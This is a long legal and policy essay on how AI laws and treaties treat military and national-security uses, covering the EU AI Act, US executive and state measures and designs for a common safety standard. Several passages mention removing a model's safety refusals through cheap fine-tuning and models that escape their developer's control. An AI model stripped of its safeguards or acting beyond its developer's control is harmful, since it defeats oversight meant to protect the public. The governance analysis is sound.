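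National security is harder than defence to separate from policing. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice defines national security and public security in similar terms and distinguishes them mainly by how serious and immediate the threat is. A company can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because the threat depends on later events. Software that searches messages for signs of a terrorist plot might be used by an intelligence service during an emergency and by the police at other times. Civil-society groups fear that governments will stretch the AI Act's national-security exclusion to cover border control.

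The article also argues that the exclusion contradicts the Court's 2020 ruling on telephone data, because the exclusion covers private companies too. I don't think this settles the matter, because that ruling concerned an existing privacy law, whereas here the EU's legislators chose not to regulate an activity. The ruling does limit the exclusion's practical effect, since EU data protection law still applies to many security systems that use personal data from private companies.

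Nobody has to apply for the exclusion, register it or announce that they rely on it. The Commission and national authorities supervise its limits and may interpret them differently until somebody brings a case to the Court.

### Does the exclusion cover general-purpose models?

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. The model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, with an interface and other components. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

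Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These are the rules that matter most for frontier models.

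The defence exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". Two other paragraphs of Article 2, on scientific research and on development before a product goes on sale, mention both "AI systems" and "AI models", so the drafters evidently knew how to exclude models. Read literally, the defence exclusion exempts a targeting tool, but the company that supplies the model inside it keeps all its duties as a model provider.

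There are good arguments against the literal reading. The first rule in Article 2(3) protects the member states' powers over national security "in any event", without distinguishing models from systems. If a defence ministry commissioned a model trained on classified reports, a duty to show the Commission how the model performs could expose what the ministry knows. The reasons in Recital 24 would apply equally to such a model, although the recital also mentions only systems.

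The literal reading is more convincing for a model that is also sold to the public, because the provider has to test it anyway and the military customer adds no new duty. The member states' powers are a stronger objection for a model built only for a ministry. The Court has not ruled on either case.

### A public model, a military version and a police customer

Developers already make separate versions of their models for security customers. In June 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. The company said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

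Suppose a company does something similar in the EU. It sells a chatbot to the public, and army staff start using it to summarise reports. The company then trains the same model further on military data, removes the model's refusals to discuss weapons, and sells the result to a defence ministry as a tool for analysing intelligence. Two years later it offers that tool to the police.

| Stage | The product | The model inside it |
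|---|---|---|
| The public buys the chatbot | Covered | Covered |
| Army staff use the chatbot | The army's use is excluded, the company's duties continue | Covered |
| The ministry buys the military version | Excluded | Disputed |
| The police buy the military version | Covered, and high-risk for some uses | Covered |

The third stage is the hardest. Guidelines the Commission published in 2025 treat a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The provider would then have to consider the military version when assessing the model's risks, unless Article 2(3) also exempts models.

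The answer could change if a separate defence contractor makes the modifications. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computing power. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the contractor could use up to 10^25 more without exceeding that limit. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power. The contractor could therefore change the model's safety behaviour without taking on a provider's duties, whatever Article 2(3) means.

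At the fourth stage, the civil rules apply to the tool. If the company sells it to the police, the company must comply as its provider. If the army lends it to them, Recital 24 makes the police responsible, because they are using it for the new purpose. Some police uses, such as judging the reliability of evidence, count as high-risk. For these, once the Act's high-risk rules take effect, the provider will have to document the training data, manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight.

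The company may be unable to document data that the ministry classifies. It could ask the ministry to release the records, retrain the model on other data or give up the sale. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that assessment at this point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice.

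Gambula is right that military systems are checked, but the checks assess their fitness for military use. An army may reasonably certify a tool that recognises tanks from the air, but a police force could learn very little from that certificate about how accurately the tool recognises people in a crowd. The civil assessment also has a gap, because authorities can, for exceptional reasons of public security, allow a high-risk system into service before its assessment is complete. In an emergency, the police can start using the system before requesting authorisation.

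Suppliers to both the civilian and military markets may not need separate systems, because an army can buy one that complies with the Act. A non-compliant version makes sense only if the army wants something that the Act forbids or makes expensive. The Verfassungsblog article predicts that these suppliers will need at least two types of system, one compliant and one not, but it also doubts that developing a non-compliant system just to avoid the Act would be profitable.

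The EU also funds military technology that could move into civilian use. The European Defence Fund has given €18 million to FaRADAI, a project on military AI that learns from little data, and €13.5 million to EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyber attacks on military networks. Companies in both projects also make dual-use AI, although one of them, HENSOLDT, says nobody has deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. According to Besliu, no single EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after a project ends.

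### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 contains two carve-outs of different strength. Under the weaker one, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but may choose to. If it doesn't, it must still keep those activities consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

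Matters relating to national defence, by contrast, "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. The exclusion therefore reflects the limits of the institution more than any judgment about military AI. Because the convention attaches a residual duty to national security but not to defence, governments have a reason to describe borderline projects as defence. Other treaties still apply under either description. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, does not exclude national security.

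In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, and limited both to "the non-military domain". It kept the same limit in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. This limit is hard to apply to hacking. The panel could presumably study how well a model finds software weaknesses when criminals use it, but not when a military cyber command uses it for the same task.

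The General Assembly deals with military AI separately from civil AI. In December 2024 it affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Neither the civil nor the military resolutions bind governments, so separating them affects who discusses each topic more than it affects governments' duties. The separation probably also helped the United States and China support each other's resolutions.

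### American state laws

Several US states have filled part of the federal gap. The US Constitution bars states from regulating how the federal government carries out its own functions, so no state could dictate how the Air Force uses a model. But a state can regulate the company that sells the model and decide whether those rules cover the company's work for the armed forces.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York revised its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2026 to follow California's closely.

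California's law defines risk to exclude lawful federal activity, which is a narrower carve-out than an exclusion for military customers. A developer that sells the Pentagon a model for cyber operations need not assess the danger that a lawful operation goes wrong and damages hospitals abroad. But it must still assess the danger that the model escapes control during the company's own testing, because that testing is not a federal activity. California could apply the law to a military operation only by arguing that the operation was unlawful. It would be unlikely to win that argument and might not know enough about the operation to attempt it.

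Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, as first enacted, instead exempted work under Defense Department contracts unless the system helped to make decisions about jobs or housing. A company that built recruitment software for a military base would therefore have had the same duties as any other supplier of such software.

### Security agencies as testers of civilian models

The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order sets out the following procedure.

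1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber agency develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber attack and defence.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the classified threshold. The director of the NSA, which collects foreign signals intelligence and belongs to the Defense Department, decides after consulting other officials.
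3. If the model crosses the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

The procedure is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

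Civilian officials previously had a larger role. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in May that Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving models to the Commerce Department's testing centre before release since 2024. The order mentions the Commerce Department only as a body to consult. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft did not include even that role, and it allowed the government 90 days of access. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

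There is a good case for giving the NSA this job. It knows more than a civilian agency about how states break into computers, and a public test would show attackers which models to use and let developers train their models to pass or fail. The drawback is that nobody outside the agency can find a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides who meets it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances, assess the models independently, and that the government's civilian standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take some time but need not reveal the tests.

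The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so it also has its own interest in models that find unknown weaknesses in software. It may learn of those weaknesses up to a month before the companies that need to fix them. The order requires protections on how the government uses the models, but leaves the content of those protections to an unpublished framework.

### An unpublished framework

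The administration finalised that framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Because the framework is secret, outsiders have judged the system mainly by what happened to two companies in June.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, following concerns that users could bypass their safety features. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. More than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. Four days later the government lifted the restrictions, except that organisations outside the United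 States still could not use Mythos. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. OpenAI did not release it generally until the administration agreed in July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licence in practice. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government influenced the release. But two episodes in one month do not establish a settled system, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that a company that loses access to the market through an export control or an informal request has no published standard to point to, and a court has little to test the government's reasons against.

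The secrecy also affects other governments. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations.

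The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, still listed sharing models with foreign governments as a question the unpublished framework leaves open. Britain's access now seems to depend on a decision that Washington can change again without amending any public rule.

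In late September six technology companies also signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", now the administration's official term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary too, so it gives no outside body the power to enforce these promises.

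### What the Pentagon requires of itself

These measures concern how companies release models. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, mostly decides how the American armed forces use models. Its best-known rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which it last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

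This is looser than a rule that a person must approve every strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as human-supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, are exempt from review. The directive covers weapons, and a language model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve is probably not a weapon.

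A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, and to monitor it in use. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so the military follows separate Pentagon rules. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, which would remove limits that suppliers had set.

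### Frontier models in military use

The U.S. military already uses frontier models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Claude ran in classified military systems, and American forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a summary of Al Jazeera and Reuters reports in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC, says the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran. OpenAI has its own contract for classified systems.

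The contracts and the companies' own statements are solid evidence. The accounts of particular operations are second-hand. Outsiders can't tell from them how much a model influenced any decision, because summarising intercepted messages and choosing targets both count as "supporting" an operation.

### Limits in company contracts

Because no statute sets out what an American commander may do with a language model, suppliers' contracts have become one of the few outside limits. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far such contracts can restrict military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Talks collapsed in early 2026, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to companies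 linked to foreign adversaries. The designation barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The department made a designation under each of two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

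According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's software was "subject to manipulation" by the company. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. The court also cited the model's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had later resolved.

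A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change its equipment or withhold it during an operation. But every company that trains and updates its own model could influence it in the same way, and a developer can only enforce a safety limit if it keeps some control. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling lets the government apply a law written for hostile foreign actors to any contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court to deny the request on 18 November. The designation remained in force while the request was pending.

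Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended it on CNBC two days later. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits the company had publicly insisted on. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not use it for war or supply chain activities, which leaves room for other uses.

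OpenAI has kept its Pentagon contract although it describes limits similar to Anthropic's. In principles published in July 2026, it said that its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording of the contract may explain part of the difference. The limit on autonomous weapons, in the language OpenAI released when it made the agreement, applied where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon can easily accept that limit because it writes the policy. Politics may explain the rest, since Judge Lin found that the department had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

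Even a strict contract covers only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy another company's model. Once a model runs on a classified network, its developer may see little of what users do with it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Such legislation would bind all suppliers and the department.

### The understanding between Trump and Xi

The United States and China came closest to a shared rule on military AI when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. He put it in three ways, which do not mean the same thing:

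- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

If a general orders an attack and then lets a swarm of drones choose its own targets, the operation satisfies the third version, because a person launched it. It probably breaks the first, because nobody took part in choosing particular targets. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action. If the third version is the real one, both armed forces can probably comply without changing anything they do.

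According to VOA, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a more general phrase also found in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

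Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Under any of Bessent's three versions, an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but may not have time to disagree.

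## What would a defence carve-out do to a common AI safety standard?

Aviation, nuclear, chemicals and trade law all had to decide how to treat armed forces, and a common AI safety standard would have to do the same. Such a standard would harmonize tests and precautions for developers of powerful models. The table compares four older carve-outs and the one in the EU's AI Act on the five questions.

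| Carve-out | What does it cover? | Who decides? | Who can review? | What duty remains? | How does a thing return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 3 | Aircraft in military, customs or police service | Each state at first | ICAO Council, then the International Court of Justice | Due regard for civil aircraft | Its use changes |
| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 14 | Nuclear material in a non-explosive military activity | The state, after arranging terms with the IAEA | Unsettled | Reporting the total quantity and composition | The material goes back to peaceful use |
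| REACH, Article 2(3) | Substances needed for defence | A national authority | National and EU courts | Workplace and pollution law | The exemption ends, or the use becomes civil |
| GATT, Article XXI | Trade measures for essential security | The state judges necessity | A WTO panel, in part | Good faith | The state lifts the measure |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The supplier or user | National authorities, the Commission and the EU Court | None in the Act itself | Its use changes |

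Only the nuclear clause requires a government to notify an international body before using it, and the AI Act requires the least of those who rely on its clause.

### Where the older regimes stop being a guide

A developer can serve the same trained model to civil and military users. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes putting the company's models into classified systems, and the public uses its models too. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), modern AI weapons also rely on models that developers first built for civilians. A clause that exempts "military AI" from the rules could therefore also exempt a product that millions of civilians use.

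Nuclear-style accounting also works less well for AI models because they can be copied. Inspectors can audit uranium because a kilogram can be in only one place, but a government could return one copy of a model to civil inspection and keep another. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that computing hardware does not have this problem, because a chip in one country's data centre cannot also be in another's. Most proposals for checking AI agreements therefore rely on counting chips.

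A second difference is that harm from a model does not stay with its user. Due regard protects airliners because a fighter can keep its distance, but nobody can keep a safe distance from a model that a thief has copied or that has escaped its developer's control. Trager and colleagues note that determined states can steal AI systems, and that running an advanced model takes far less computing power than creating one. Unlike someone who steals a fighter, someone who steals weights can run as many copies as he has chips for. A classified network is probably harder to rob than a company's servers, so the exempt side might be safer from theft.

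Finally, a defence carve-out may exempt the most capable systems. The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves out submarines but still covers the largest reactors, because a submarine's reactor is much smaller than a power station's. With AI, the danger often comes from capability itself, which armed forces also want. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability but leaves military settings out of its study, while acknowledging their importance. The most capable model would meet that definition but fall outside the study if only an intelligence agency used it.

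### The case for leaving defence out

Many governments already leave defence out of their AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found carve-outs comparable to the EU's across its sample. To join a common standard that covered armed forces, these governments would therefore have to accept international rules of a kind they have declined to adopt at home.

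Trager and colleagues make the fullest argument for a civil-only regime. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets a common minimum standard. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation would check governments, as ICAO does, and national regulators would oversee companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets. The proposal leaves out military and intelligence AI for three reasons. Private companies build most frontier models, so serious risks should appear there first. Familiar kinds of regulation seem to suit civilian AI. Military arms control, though desirable, will be slow.

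Neither the United States nor China signed a declaration on military AI at an international summit in 2026, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, describes middle powers as facing a choice between leading the discussion and going without guardrails. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that in rivalry over military AI, one state's gain tends to be another's loss. That may be less true of civil AI, where common rules can benefit everyone, so tying the two together could prevent the easier agreement on civil AI.

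A carve-out may win less participation than its supporters hope. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. A government that objects to any common rules will not join just because they exempt its military. The United States won its military opt-out from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but still had not ratified the treaty decades later.

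The proposal by Trager and colleagues also defines civilian AI in two ways that can conflict. The first definition covers everything except what is "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes. The second depends on the context in which people use the technology. If a company builds a model for the public and the Pentagon also uses it, the model is civilian under the first definition, but under the second it is military when the Pentagon uses it. The first definition is better for safety because companies build nearly all of today's frontier models, but it gives a government that wants to avoid the standard a reason to take a project under its direct authority.

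Trager and colleagues answer the objection that their regime would not cover the military. They argue that much of what armed forces use is built on civil technology, so civil rules influence military AI indirectly and may become the standard people expect it to meet. Experience with civil monitoring could also help governments design checks for the military later. The argument is convincing as long as armed forces buy roughly what civilians buy. It is weaker if a supplier removes safety features for them, or if a defence ministry trains its own model.

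Another argument for a carve-out is that security agencies are well placed to do the testing themselves, because they have expertise in attacks and their own operations suffer if a model fails. A state project could still be bound by law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most mental tasks. It recommends that the US government fund a dedicated programme on ways to verify AI treaties, partly to keep open the option of slowing down by international agreement.

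However, an agency has more reason to prevent failures that hurt its own mission than failures that hurt outsiders, as the leaks from the weapons plants showed. The NSA may also want to use the hacking abilities it tests for. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that weaker risk thresholds for AI compromise national security itself. A large part of a common standard's purpose is to give foreign governments something to rely on, and secret tests can't do that, however good they are.

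### The case against

The first objection is that states will not accept restrictions that their rivals can avoid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two states whose AI systems, if developed carelessly, would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes care alone weakens its own AI industry and still faces the danger from the other's systems. A defence carve-out recreates this situation, because either state could call its leading project military. The label would be plausible, since major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments' position on military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible use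 but fears falling behind.

The strength of this argument depends on what the standard requires. If it requires tests before release, a country benefits from testing its models whatever its rival does, because its own citizens would be among the first harmed by a bad one. A rival's military projects that never reach the market do not undercut the country's companies. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would add a commercial reason to comply.

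Even one exempt project can defeat a standard that limits how capable models may become. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit, and estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A limit that covered nine projects out of ten might only determine who exceeds it first, whereas a testing requirement with the same coverage would still provide most of its benefit.

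The other objection is that developers would seek defence status to escape the burdens of the standard. But a company with that status must run secure sites, hire staff with clearances and perhaps give up foreign customers. It also comes to depend on a government that may treat it harshly, as Anthropic found. Whether a developer would leave the standard therefore depends on which burdens are greater.

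### A worked example

Suppose that three developers do all the frontier training in the world. Developer A spends $500 million a year on it, B spends $300 million and C spends $200 million. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, put the cost of creating the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars in mid-2025, so the figures are at least of a realistic order for that time. Suppose also that:

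- a common safety standard adds 20 percent to each developer's training costs
- a developer whose project counts as defence work is free of the standard
- getting and keeping that status costs a fixed amount a year, whatever the developer's size
- a dollar of spending buys everyone the same amount of training

The 20 percent is chosen for easy arithmetic and does not come from any study. At that rate, the standard costs A $100 million, B $60 million and C $40 million. Each developer leaves the standard if this cost exceeds the fixed cost of the defence route.

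| Fixed cost of the defence route, per year | Who leaves | Share of frontier training still covered |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Nobody | 100% |
| Between $60 million and $100 million | A | 50% |
| Between $40 million and $60 million | A and B | 20% |
| Less than $40 million | All three | 0% |

If the route costs $80 million, A saves $20 million by leaving the standard, and the share of training the standard covers falls from 100 to 50 percent. A no longer saves money by leaving if the route costs $100 million or more. The largest developer leaves first because its saving grows with its size while the cost of the route does not, so the standard loses its biggest models before its smaller ones.

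A government could try to keep every company under the common standard by making the defence route expensive, but a fixed price would soon be too low as training bills grew. If A's bill reached $5 billion, the route would have to cost $1 billion a year to keep A in. The route could also be much cheaper than a company would expect. A ministry that wants the model may pay for the secure site itself, and applying may take little effort, as it did when American plants could request relief from toxic emissions limits by email.

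Changing the terms of the carve-out works better than raising its price. Suppose exempt projects must meet military standards that cost 15 percent of the training bill. Leaving the common standard then saves A only 5 percent of its bill, or $25 million, B $15 million and C $10 million. All three would have paid $30 million to leave under the original terms, but now none would.

Alternatively, the carve-out could cover only models that a developer makes solely for defence. If those account for 30 percent of A's spending, $150 million is exempt and A saves $30 million. Even if A uses the exemption, 85 percent of all frontier training stays under the standard. If A must run the skipped tests before it sells a defence model to the public, it only postpones their cost for that model.

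The example leaves out several things. Developers may run many of the tests anyway, in which case they save less by leaving. But if A leaves and can still sell to the public, its lower costs put pressure on B and C, and their governments may then weaken the standard for them too.

### Duties on training, freedom in use

The Chicago Convention regulates how military aircraft affect others but not how armed forces build them. An AI standard could do the reverse, covering how developers train, test and secure a model, whoever the customer is, but not its military use. Developers would test the model before civil and military versions diverge, so nobody would need to argue about its purpose. The rules would also apply while the model is still in the laboratory, when it could already be stolen or escape. On a literal reading of its defence exclusion, the AI Act may work this way for models that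 companies also sell to the public.

Scher and colleagues show how such a duty could work without asking who owns the computers. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, the limit works out as follows:

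- 16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

A secret laboratory with 16 chips could train for a week without passing the monitoring threshold, but would need two years to reach the banned level. The rule would apply to an army's chips as it would to anyone else's.

This clarity requires a severe limit. By the same estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would forbid companies to train models similar to some that were already public in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it. A safety standard could use the same accounting but set a much higher threshold, and require tests above it instead of banning training.

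Training rules have a gap, however, because small changes to a finished model are cheap. Harack and colleagues estimate that they cost only thousands of dollars for a large open model, one whose weights anyone can download. An army could take a tested model, make it stop refusing requests and stay far below any threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could restrict the use of weapons data in frontier training, but add that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. Rules on training would cover the general danger of very capable models, but not most of what makes a particular model military.

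### A duty to report accidents

The nuclear notification convention requires a state to report a submarine accident that threatens other countries, but not the reactor's design. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes something similar in its framework for governing military AI agents. The technical details of an incident would stay classified, but the armed forces would tell a civilian oversight body that it had happened, who was accountable and what they had corrected. A warning to other governments could be shorter, perhaps giving the date a model left its network and the traces by which others could recognise it.

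The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). American officials had proposed the dialogue to give notice of AI incidents that affect national security, so the dialogue does not seem to exclude military incidents.

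*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement. Governments may still take part out of self-interest. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued that US-China talks on AI show Washington what China is doing with AI and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That motive may lead officials to join the talks, but it also gives each side a reason to disclose little.

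The precedents suggest that states report most reliably when others would find out anyway. Swedish instruments picked up the radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Harack and colleagues note that states often cannot tell who carried out a cyber attack, so a government whose model had broken into foreign networks might hope that nobody would trace the attack back to it. The Army pilots around Washington filed no reports of hazards even without fear of punishment. A reporting duty for military AI would therefore need somebody outside the armed forces to look for incidents. Still, the duty would require little of governments and expose few secrets, so they have less reason to refuse it than the other designs.

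### Military standards and cleared inspectors

Armed forces could also write AI safety standards equivalent to the civil ones, as European air forces have done with the EMARs. This reduces what a developer gains by leaving the civil standard, as the example showed. Separate standards also suit cases where the civil test makes no sense for military use. A civil standard might require a model to refuse to help design weapons, while the military version would need strict control of who can use the model.

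Deciding who checks compliance is harder. The board that oversees the American nuclear weapons plants can only advise, whereas the Navy's examiners answer to a director with real authority. Cleared inspectors for military AI would need at least the power to stop a deployment and a budget that the units they inspect do not control. The Federation of American Scientists' idea of using research centres that already hold clearances would give inspectors access but not authority.

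Security-cleared national inspectors also do little to reassure a rival state, which has no reason to trust them. Allies can reassure each other more easily, since their military aviation authorities already assess and recognise one another. Allies could accept each other's tests of military models in the same way, provided that governments do not withdraw access at short notice, as Washington briefly did with Britain's AI Security Institute.

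### Declared and temporary exemptions

Nuclear agreements are an obvious model for AI, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its proposed institutions on them. Under an AI version of paragraph 14, a government might declare a training run military and tell an international body how many chips and how much computation it uses, but not the run's purpose or data. The two sides would agree on an end date. The ordinary standard would apply again then, or earlier if anyone offered the model outside the armed forces.

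The time limit would probably burden armed forces less than it does in chemicals law, because developers replace AI models quickly, while a weapon system may need the same paint for decades. After two years, a model's capabilities would be much less secret, and the government could run the skipped tests or show that it had retired the model. The declaration would be more sensitive, because a rival could infer from the total computation how much effort a state is putting into military AI.

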